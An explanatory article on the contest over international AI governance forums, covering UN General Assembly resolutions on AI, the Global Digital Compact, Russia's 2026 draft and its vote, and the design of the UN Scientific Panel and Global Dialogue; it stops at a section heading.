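# The contest over international AI governance forums and China's role in United Nations AI bodies

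## The forums where AI rules are discussed and what each can decide

International AI governance consists of the laws, standards and informal understandings that governments, companies and experts use to try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. No single organisation runs it. The United Nations deals with AI in its General Assembly, its Security Council and dozens of agencies and programmes. The advanced economies also work through two groups of their own, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Group of Seven (G7). Since 2023, various governments have hosted AI summits that companies also attend. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the United States added Pax Silica, a partnership it leads on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, and China added the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai.

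Governments disagree over which of these forums should handle AI rules because each has more influence in some than in others. A state that can count on a majority in the General Assembly but has no seat in the G7 prefers the Assembly, while a state that loses votes there would rather work with like-minded governments. Both want to influence norms, the shared expectations about how states and companies should behave, whether or not any law backs them.

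### What a forum can produce

Five kinds of text come out of these meetings, and they differ mainly in whom they oblige to do what.

The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a seat, acts through resolutions, which are recommendations to states under the UN Charter. A resolution urging governments to test AI systems would not legally require them to do so. But the Assembly can create UN bodies, appoint people to them and fund them. In August 2025 it set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A state that objects to either can decline to take part but cannot abolish it alone.

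The General Assembly can adopt a text by consensus or by recorded vote. For a consensus adoption, the president asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody speaks, says, as in a United Nations transcript from 2026, "I hear none. It is so decided." States that stay silent may still be reluctant. Any state may instead ask for a recorded vote, which publishes each country's position. The Assembly used both methods on the day it created the Panel and the Dialogue. It adopted the text creating them without a vote but held a recorded vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, which only the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

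A treaty binds only the states that accept it. A government normally signs first and ratifies after its parliament or an equivalent body has formally consented. The best-known treaty devoted to AI is the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The convention is also open to non-members. It lets each party choose how to deal with risks from private companies, and it does not cover national defence. WAICO is also based on a treaty, and China became the first of its 38 founding members to ratify in November 2026, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

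Technical standards, which are agreed specifications or test methods, are voluntary, but they gain force when a law, contract or public tender refers to them. World Trade Organization rules also give them weight by asking governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that the Secretary-General convened in 2023, counted 3 AI standards from the main international bodies in 2018 and 117 by June 2024. It complained that these standards had no agreed definitions of basic terms such as fairness, safety and transparency. Two products can therefore each meet a "safety" standard after passing quite different tests.

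Scientific assessments are not binding, but they are useful because they narrow what governments can plausibly dispute. The UN's 40-member Scientific Panel presented its first report in July 2026, and its co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

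Political declarations are the quickest texts to produce and the easiest to drop. Leaders or ministers sign them, and the only penalty for ignoring them is embarrassment. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process includes a voluntary framework for companies to report how they manage AI risks. The framework was updated in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that G7 leaders left the process out of their texts when they met at Évian, France, a month later. Pax Silica also rests on a non-binding declaration, which had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026.

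Nearly everything written specifically about AI is soft in this sense. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence listed 29 AI-specific documents from the UN and related organisations and found none of them binding. It also listed 27 instruments on other subjects that may apply to AI, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and 23 of those are binding. The binding law that applies to AI was therefore mostly written without AI in mind, and lawyers have to work out how it applies. According to the Scientific Panel's 2026 report, as summarised in Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the wider field has more than 40 types of governance instrument, which are largely voluntary and concentrated at the level of companies.

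### Who belongs and who decides

| Forum | Members | How it decides | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | Consensus, or a vote with one vote per state; important questions need two-thirds | Resolutions, which bind the UN's own machinery but not states' conduct |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member | Decisions on peace and security that can bind every UN member; also debates and statements |
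| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Nearly every state; companies and universities may join without a vote at its treaty conferences | Governments vote at conferences; technical groups work mostly by consensus | Voluntary technical standards, plus binding treaties on matters such as radio spectrum |
| International Organization for Standardization and International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) | One national standards body per country, some of them private | Two-thirds of participating bodies that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Voluntary technical standards |
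| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States; the EU also attends | Consensus | Political declarations and voluntary codes |
| OECD | Mostly high-income democracies | Consensus | Recommendations such as the 2019 AI Principles, which non-members may also adopt |
| AI summits | Whomever the host invites, companies included | Each government chooses whether to sign | Political declarations |
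| WAICO | 38 founding states | Governments decide; China's official summary of the treaty gives no voting rule | Cooperation and capacity-building programmes under a founding treaty |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Each government chooses whether to sign | A non-binding declaration and supply-chain projects |

The Global Dialogue is not in the table because it makes no decisions. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a non-negotiating format in which governments, companies and scientists share experience and discuss the Scientific Panel's findings.

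Membership and voting rules determine which countries have the advantage in each forum. The Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, has more than 130 members and is supported by China. If its members vote together, they can carry any vote in the General Assembly, including those that require a two-thirds majority. The same countries have no vote in the G7. The United States, China and Russia each have a veto in the Security Council, so none of them can use the Council against another.

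### Why the contest grew

In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, five delegations mentioned AI in the General Debate, the annual round of leaders' speeches at the UN General Assembly. In 2026, 128 did. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, gave both figures when he closed the debate and said that more delegations had raised AI than climate change or human rights, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reported that 194 delegations spoke, so about two in three mentioned AI. A mention can be a single sentence, so the count measures attention and shows little about what the speakers wanted.

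Many of those speakers come from countries that had no part in the early rule-making. For its 2024 report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence checked which states had joined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 AI principles of 2019, the group drafting the Council of Europe convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that 118 states had joined none of them. Of these, 48 were from Africa, 44 from Asia and the Pacific, 25 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and one from Eastern Europe. Every state in the Western group had joined at least one.

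This result depends partly on which initiatives were sampled. Only G7 members can be party to a G7 ministers' statement, so including one guaranteed that no more than seven countries could belong to all seven initiatives, the number given in the companion finding. The Advisory Body also left out regional initiatives and UN texts, and it did not count a country as involved merely because the African Union or the EU was. Some of the seven initiatives were open to new members, so the countries absent from them had not always been excluded. The count stops in May 2024, but Camelli and de Mooij used it in January 2026 for countries that "remain excluded". ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) makes the looser claim that over 100 countries have no meaningful voice.

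Even after those adjustments, the gap is large. It matters politically because the 118 states are a majority of the General Assembly on their own. Whoever offers them a seat, money or computing power can hope for their votes, so both China and the United States have reason to care what they think.

### The two standing disputes

One dispute is over who may take part. Governments make the decisions in a multilateral forum, usually with one vote per state, while a multistakeholder forum also includes companies, researchers and civil society. Diplomats argued about this for the internet long before AI. At an ITU conference in Dubai in 2012, the United States and dozens of other countries refused to sign a revised telecommunications treaty, largely because they feared it would extend government control over the internet.

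Those who want governments in charge point out that states are formally equal and that companies answer to shareholders. If technology firms join the negotiations, small countries must bargain with them as well as with the great powers. Camelli and de Mooij raise this risk, even though they want the firms included. The case for including participants other than governments is partly practical, since a handful of companies hold the most capable models and know the most about them. It is also partly about freedom, because some of the governments in a government-only forum censor their own citizens.

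There is some evidence that a forum's agenda depends on who takes part. UN organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing, data and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. People chose whether to write in, so the submissions are not a representative sample. But a forum that only governments control would probably spend more time on access to AI and less on its dangers.

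Hardly any forum follows either model strictly. At Évian the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies. The ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission has about 44 members and mixes presidents with executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. The current debate is over whether company executives may help write a text or only comment on it.

The other dispute is over whether the UN should be the "main channel" for AI rules, a phrase Chinese diplomats favour, or one forum among many. The UN's chief advantage is its universal membership. Camelli and de Mooij argue that no other forum can address sovereignty, fairness and safety together, and the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence reasoned that any future red line, comparable to the ban on human cloning, could be enforced only if the whole world accepted it.

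Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster than the UN on technical standards. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that having several centres of effort makes governance more resilient, because a failure at one does not stop the rest. Chatham House doubts that the UN process can constrain the United States or China and thinks it would be most useful for linking smaller coalitions and making their rules compatible.

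Which forum is suitable depends on the problem. The Scientific Panel put the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. An agreement between those two states would therefore address most of the danger from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and adding the other 191 UN member states would make little difference at first. The G7 cannot produce such an agreement because China is not a member. Unequal access to the technology mainly concerns countries without computing power, so a forum that excludes them cannot settle it.

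### Where the powers stand

Until January 2025 the United States treated the UN as one useful forum among several. It sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, and belonged to all seven of the initiatives outside the UN in the Advisory Body's sample. The Trump administration changed this approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the United States objected strongly when the Assembly approved the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026. It still sent a White House adviser to Geneva that July, who spoke in favour of adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves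 liberty.

China wants governments in charge of international AI governance and the UN at its centre. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it asked states to respect one another's sovereignty, called for a larger voice for developing countries and backed talks within the UN on an international institution for AI. It has since founded an institution itself, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which President Xi Jinping presented as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

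The European Union regulates AI through a binding law, the AI Act, and internationally it supports both the UN process and the smaller groups. Roberto Viola, a European Commission official, spoke for the EU in Geneva. He stressed that a credible and independent scientific baseline was needed and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU had joined Pax Silica days earlier.

Russia prioritises state sovereignty in AI governance. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, its deputy ambassador Dmitry Polyanskiy opposed any supranational body to oversee the technology. Russia did not object to WAICO, an organisation of sovereign states in Shanghai, and signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026.

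For the Group of 77, the main issue is access. Its leaders, meeting in Havana in September 2023, condemned technological monopolies that hold back developing countries. Cuba, a member, asked in the 2025 General Debate for common norms to be set at the UN as soon as possible, according to Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, a summary compiled by people and AI tools. Digital Watch also lists three countries outside the bloc, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, among those that wanted gaps in AI capacity closed.

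### Moving an issue or founding a rival

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, distinguish two strategies that states use when a forum will not give them what they want. In regime shifting, a coalition takes an issue to another existing forum with a more favorable mandate or voting rule and uses that forum to challenge the first. In competitive regime creation, the coalition founds a new institution for the same purpose.

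Morse and Keohane's main example of shifting is intellectual property. In the late 1970s US companies wanted stronger patent protection in developing countries and went to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency where each country had one vote. Developing countries used their votes to push for weaker obligations. The developed countries then moved the subject into the world trade talks. Developing countries misjudged how far the new negotiations would reach and feared losing access to the trading system if they refused. The resulting 1994 agreement set minimum standards that states can enforce through trade disputes. As examples of competitive creation, Morse and Keohane cite the International Renewable Energy Agency and Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which donors set up in part to break the World Health Organization's hold on global health policy.

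The concept covers only conflict between institutions, so two blocs voting against each other inside the General Assembly do not qualify. The coalition must first fail to change the old institution from within, and it must have an alternative. If its threat to leave is credible and nobody has the power to block reform, the old institution will normally adapt. Contestation becomes possible when others doubt the threat, or when a state or a bureaucracy with a veto blocks reform.

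Contestation also does not always weaken cooperation. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that because setting up or moving to a rival forum is burdensome, doing so proves that a coalition is serious, which can break a deadlock in the long run. One of Morse and Keohane's cases is consistent with this. After the European Union's top court struck down European rules implementing UN terrorism sanctions, the Security Council let people on the sanctions list appeal to an independent official, and later strengthened that official's powers.

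American conduct since 2025 looks much like the patent case: a powerful state that lacks a majority in a forum where each country has one vote puts its effort into groups it can lead. The new institutions fit the definition less neatly, because Morse and Keohane require the challenger's rules to conflict with those of an existing body or to modify them significantly. WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. By its stated purposes, then, it competes more clearly with the OECD and the G7 than with the UN, although Tanner and colleagues see in it an ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance. Pax Silica deals mostly with supply chains, on which the UN's AI bodies have no rules to challenge. It comes closer to competing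 over norms in the joint statement from its June 2026 summit, in which the United States and 34 other countries endorsed a pro-growth approach to AI.

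## How General Assembly resolutions on AI are sponsored, worded and voted

General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind states, so governments fight mainly over their wording, which matters because diplomats reuse it. A negotiator who wants a phrase in a new draft can point to an older resolution that contains it and argue that every government has already accepted it. A government that refuses must explain what has changed. UN delegates call such phrases "agreed language". When Rahman closed the General Debate in September 2026, he wanted AI governance to be "human-centered, inclusive and attentive to the needs of developing countries", Xinhua reported. The Assembly's 2024 AI resolutions contain close equivalents of all three descriptions.

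### From a first draft to a decision

The sponsor of a resolution, which can be any UN member or a group of them, writes the first draft and runs the negotiation. The United States, China, Russia and Tajikistan have all sponsored texts on AI. Tajikistan's resolution invites UN agencies to support capacity-building programmes and contribute to an annual International Day, according to International Diplomat. The Group of 77 sponsors many of the drafts in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes all 193 UN members.

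The sponsor then collects co-sponsors, which are states that publicly back the draft before the Assembly decides. Delegations sign up through an online portal or in the room. In a United Nations transcript from 2025, a committee secretary reads out the new names and asks anyone missing to press the speaker button. Co-sponsoring has a political use but creates no legal duty. A long list of co-sponsors from several regions shows a reluctant government that it may be nearly alone if it objects.

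Most of the bargaining takes place in informal meetings, where the sponsor circulates successive revisions. Negotiators often settle a dispute by keeping the contested phrase and adding a qualifier. For example, developing countries have long asked for technology transfer, and richer countries accept it when the text includes "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of the technology free to refuse. Similarly, adding "within existing resources" lets the Assembly ask for a report without raising the budget.

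When a qualifier is not enough to win agreement, the sponsor weakens the commitment itself. This happened in the 2025 negotiations over resolution 79/325, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, published by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, traces the change. The third revision of the draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The fourth replaced it with intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration of "common understandings". The final version provides for no negotiated outcome, only material to feed into a later review. This change kept the text acceptable to everyone in August 2025, and it came up again when Russia submitted its own draft a year later.

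A government can put its reservations on record even when a draft passes by consensus. Argentina told the Second Committee in 2025 that it disassociated itself from every paragraph out of line with its foreign policy, according to a United Nations transcript. To go further, a government can request a recorded vote on the whole text or on a single paragraph. It can also propose an amendment, which the committee must vote on before it acts on the draft.

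After a vote in 2025, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia said they had meant to vote in favour, and the official General Assembly voting list includes their corrections in a note. When a committee approves a draft resolution, it recommends the draft in a report to the plenary, the full Assembly, which makes the final decision. The plenary rarely reverses the committee's result because the same states sit in both. The two AI resolutions of 2024 went straight to the plenary, while Russia's draft of 2026 went through the Second Committee.

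### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, the US-led A/RES/78/265, by consensus on 21 March 2024, as China News Service (2024) reported in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*. The resolution had 123 co-sponsors, including China.

China circulated its own draft three months later. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) lists 28 original sponsors, half of them African and none Western. Others joined before the decision, including Australia, Austria and Belgium, according to a United Nations library record. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 1 July as A/RES/78/311, with American support.

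| Subject | US-led text, A/RES/78/265 | China-led text, A/RES/78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Encourages states to test for risks and reduce them before AI systems go into use | AI systems "should be safe, secure and trustworthy"; states should "consider the benefits and risks" of scaling up digital tools |
| Human rights | States should "refrain from or cease the use of" AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected"; states should act against racism, discrimination and algorithmic bias |
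| Development | AI should speed up progress on all 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030 | The same 17 goals, with capacity-building in developing countries as the main subject |
| Access to technology | Assistance towards "inclusive and equitable access" to the benefits | "Transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms" and a "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| The UN's role | The UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe AI | The UN plays a "central and coordinating role in international development cooperation" |
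| Military AI | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

In the July text, China's drafters copied the definition of trustworthy AI from the American text of March almost word for word, including its eleven-stage life cycle from "pre-design" to "decommissioning" and its requirement that systems be "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive". They left out the American references to preserving privacy and to responsibility, and added a principle of "artificial intelligence for good for all". A government that had accepted the March text could therefore hardly object to the core of the July one.

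The two resolutions differ in what they call on states to do. On safety, the US-led resolution names actions, such as evaluating systems before deployment and developing watermarks that identify machine-made images and text. The China-led one repeats the adjectives safe, secure and trustworthy but does not call for testing, so a government could follow it fully without examining a model. Both texts require respect for human rights, but only the US-led one adds that some systems should therefore not be used.

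China's text is more specific about access. It encourages countries that can afford it to share knowledge, train staff and set up joint research laboratories, and it asks the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" and expresses concern that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter "could hinder the development and innovation of artificial intelligence". Both passages were probably aimed at the controls that the United States has placed on sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Neither names a country or mentions export controls, so Washington could accept them and deny that they applied.

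The draft's language on the UN is more modest than China's usual demand that the UN be the main channel for AI rules. It gives the UN a "central and coordinating role" only in development cooperation, where few states would dispute it. On AI itself, it gives the UN an important role in capacity-building. The American resolution arguably goes further, since it credits the UN with a unique contribution to consensus on what safe AI is.

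Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary and described the American one as more general and the Chinese one as focused on capacity-building. Part of his remarks appears in *United Nations China US Artificial Intelligence*, an Associated Press photo caption on the site of the Bulgarian news agency BTA. His description is fair, but it doesn't explain why rivals would help each other achieve a diplomatic success.

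Opposing the first AI resolution, in March 2024, would have contradicted China's own claim that the UN should lead on AI. The resolution excluded military systems and imposed no obligation on Chinese companies, and co-sponsoring it gave Beijing a reason to expect the same support for its own resolution. The Biden administration had used the March text to present the United States as a partner on development, so it would have been awkward to vote three months later against China's resolution, which backed training and infrastructure for poor countries. That resolution's qualifiers on technology transfer also protected American companies. Both governments gave only verbal support. The 2024 consensus therefore shows that neither saw much danger in the other's text, but it doesn't show that they agreed on how to govern AI.

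### The Global Digital Compact

In September 2024 the Assembly moved from general encouragement to decisions about institutions. The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted on 22 September as resolution 79/1. It covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI, and it is no more binding on states than the two earlier resolutions. Its AI chapter nevertheless gave the UN work to do:

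- Governments committed themselves to establishing the Scientific Panel, with balanced geographical representation, to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects.
- They agreed to start the Global Dialogue, open to governments and other stakeholders, on the margins of existing UN meetings.
- They called on standards organisations to develop AI standards that work together and uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights.
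- They asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building in developing countries.
- They scheduled a high-level review of the whole Compact for the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

That list includes both the American emphasis on safety and rights and the Chinese emphasis on capacity. The commitments vary in strength. Governments promised to create two bodies and could later check whether they had done so, but on financing they only asked for options and relied on voluntary contributions.

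The Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact by consensus, but only after a procedural vote. Russia objected that negotiators had ignored its concerns and proposed an amendment to the Pact on non-interference in matters within states' domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Russia then chose not to force a vote on the Pact itself.

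The Compact left the details of how the Panel and the Dialogue would work for later. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, member states began negotiating them in January 2025, and the June 2025 revision explicitly limited the scope to non-military AI. The resulting resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), cites the Compact as its basis.

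### The Russian draft of November 2026

Russia's draft, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, addressed the two bodies after their first year. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said it was meant to sum up that first cycle "in an intergovernmental format" and confirm that member states supported it. The legal news agency RAPSI reported his explanation most fully, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026).

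The draft has 13 points. Accounts of the vote describe its themes without listing the points one by one:

- It affirms the UN's role as a place to discuss AI and supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- It calls for stronger technological capacity, technology transfer and a narrower digital divide.
- It seeks to preserve cultural and linguistic diversity.
- It endorses digital sovereignty, the claim that each state may choose its own path in developing and regulating digital technology.
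- It covers only non-military uses of AI.
- It requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

Much of this is agreed language. The newspaper Kommersant (2026), in *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ*, quotes the passage on human rights, under which rights and freedoms must be "respected, protected and promoted" throughout an AI system's life cycle. The US-led resolution of March 2024 contains the same formula, but follows it with a call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Neither Kommersant nor RAPSI mentions such a call in the Russian draft. Technology transfer, linguistic diversity and the digital divide all appear in China's text of July 2024.

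Russia's mission to the UN said that a single text with majority support had combined these provisions for the first time. The inclusion of digital sovereignty justifies the word "first", since the Chinese draft of 2024 does not address it. The Russian draft also appears to broaden the UN's "central and coordinating role", which in 2024 concerned development cooperation. RAPSI reports that the Russian text applies a central coordinating role to the global discussion of AI, which is much closer to what Moscow and Beijing want. The UN's own summary is narrower and refers to bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development.

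Leaving out military uses followed the 2024 precedent and spared Russia a separate dispute. Russia did not want UN rules on military AI. It and the United States had both voted against a resolution on the subject in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

### Why states voted as they did

Chumakov said that during the negotiations other delegations had accused Russia of creating a parallel negotiating process, quoting selectively from the Global Dialogue co-chairs' summary, and paying too much attention to open-source technology, meaning software that anyone may inspect and reuse. He said Russia removed the most difficult passages and included proposals from several regional groups. These changes did not satisfy every delegation, and EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which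 relays the UN press release, gives the reasons delegations stated in the meeting.

| Delegation | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Objected | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally |
| Ireland, for the European Union | Objected | The draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before talks on substance |
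| United Kingdom | Objected | The vote itself proved that the text lacked consensus |
| Canada, also for Australia and New Zealand | Objected | Mainly procedural concerns |
| Mexico | In favour | States should respect the mandates the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poor countries had no secured funding to take part meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue |
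| Cuba | Supported the draft's aims | Developing countries need a real part in creating AI, using it and setting its rules |

The American complaint about favoured technologies probably refers to open source. China's 2024 text had addressed this concern by praising open-source software "among other methods and business models" and mentioning its risks. Russia said it had toned down its own passages on open source, but the United States was still dissatisfied.

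The European objection makes more sense in light of the 2025 negotiations, when governments agreed that the Global Dialogue would feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact and dropped the idea of negotiating a declaration. A resolution that draws lessons from the Dialogue before that review would bring back a negotiated text. Russia replied that its draft duplicated no process. The text can be read either way, since it creates no new body but records governments' conclusions earlier than planned. Although none gave this as a reason, some opponents may also have disliked the sponsor more than the text, as many European governments have been reluctant to support Russian initiatives since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

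Zambia abstained on a text that praised participation but did not fund it, and its abstention has little to do with either argument. A delegation from a poor country needs money for flights, hotels and expert staff to attend the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Zambia had been one of China's original co-sponsors in July 2024, so its support for capacity-building was not in doubt.

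Russia explained the vote differently. Chumakov told the state news agency RIA Novosti, in remarks which Kommersant reprinted, that Western states were trying to put off important decisions under various pretexts. Vesti (2026), on the state broadcaster's site, described the draft in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* as a stand against a monopoly of AI by chosen states or companies. Chumakov also denied any intention to split the consensus on AI.

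China voted in favour, as did Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), which cites the state news agency TASS. China did not co-sponsor the draft, and EconoTimes records no explanation of vote from it. It was less active than in July 2024, when it assembled 27 original partners behind its own text. China's vote is consistent with its position on the UN and digital sovereignty, but does not make the Russian draft a Chinese initiative.

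### Counting the votes

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, but reports differ on the number of abstentions. Russian outlets give 42, while the UN press release, as relayed by EconoTimes, gives 47. The UN figure is better, partly because it fits the attendance. With 47 abstentions, 183 states took part, and two other votes at the same meeting total 183 and 184. With 42, the total would be 178. The draft on trade also drew 47 abstentions, so the figure could have been copied from that vote by mistake, but this would not affect the result.

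The vote took place on 24 November in New York. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported the result at 04:49 Greenwich Mean Time on 25 November, which was 23:49 on 24 November in New York. EconoTimes gives the date of the press release, 25 November.

Abstentions do not count towards the majority under Assembly rules, so the draft passed with 58 per cent of the vote, 79 to 57. A committee needs only a simple majority. The plenary requires two-thirds on important questions such as peace and security or the UN budget, and with 57 states against, the draft would have needed 114 in favour to meet that threshold. The 79 states that voted for it make up 41 per cent of the UN's membership.

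The Assembly appears to have gone from full agreement in 2024 to an open split in little more than two years. Some of that change concerns the United States and UN texts in general. At the meeting that considered the Russian draft, the committee put 12 of its 13 texts to a vote. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that the committee voted on nine of another 12 drafts the same day, and that the United States opposed several of them. A year earlier, the United States and Argentina cast the only votes against a resolution on information technology for development, while the United Kingdom and Ukraine voted for it. In February 2026 the United States requested the recorded vote on appointments to the Scientific Panel, according to a United Nations meeting record. A vote on an AI text in November 2026 was therefore unremarkable.

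Unusually many states voted against Russia's AI text. Only three voted against the trade draft at the same meeting, and only three opposed one on sand and dust storms. Opposition to the AI text reached well beyond the United States and its few regular partners in such votes. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against it, although they still accept most UN development texts.

The vote is also weak evidence that developing countries form a bloc behind Russia and China. The trade draft received 134 votes, 55 more than the AI draft. Over 50 of the Group of 77's 130-odd members did not support Russia's text, even though it promised them technology and capacity. Paraguay and Zambia are both members. Russian diplomats can now cite the fact that a majority of those voting endorsed digital sovereignty. But they can't present it as agreed language, as China could when it reused the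 American definition in 2024, because 57 governments voted against the text.

The recorded objections concern procedure, money and the treatment of different technologies, and both sides kept the human rights wording from 2024. So the vote does not establish that states now disagree about whether AI should be safe or respect human rights.

The plenary must still approve the draft, which Sputnik and RAPSI expected it to do in December 2026. No outlet had reported a plenary vote by 5 December. A simple majority will be enough unless the Assembly decides to treat the matter as an important question, so the draft will pass if states vote as they did in committee. Its sponsors could then cite a General Assembly resolution at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 and at the review of the Compact.

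## The UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

Resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, created the Scientific Panel, a body of scientists that assesses AI, and the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern it. Governments spent seven months bargaining over the two, mostly about who would choose the scientists, even though neither body can make rules. Whoever chooses the scientists has some influence over which risks and needs the UN treats as established fact.

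### What the resolution set up

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, without taking instructions from governments or employers. Each year they review existing research and write one summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may also publish shorter thematic briefs, form working groups and consult outside experts. The members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year. Governments can comment at these briefings, but the resolution gives them no power to approve or amend the report.

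Older scientific bodies, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), work differently from the AI panel. Governments help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summary for policymakers. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who represented the developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, thinks the AI panel's design made it faster and more independent but removed some of the review that makes the older bodies' reports hard to dispute.

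Choosing the members takes four steps:

1. The Secretary-General publishes criteria and launches an open call for candidates. Governments may nominate people.
2. Every candidate discloses financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Those who join the Panel must keep their disclosures up to date.
3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 names, weighing expertise, discipline, region, gender and countries' levels of technological development, and giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations.
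4. The General Assembly appoints the members.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The conflict-of-interest rule has strict disclosure requirements, but it does not assign anyone to review the declarations, require their publication or define when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society take part in the main session, which includes a segment for ministers. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the topics and write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. But the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI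 governance. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact.

Neither body received new money. The UN Secretariat supports them within existing resources, and donors may add voluntary contributions, which must be made public.

### What governments bargained away

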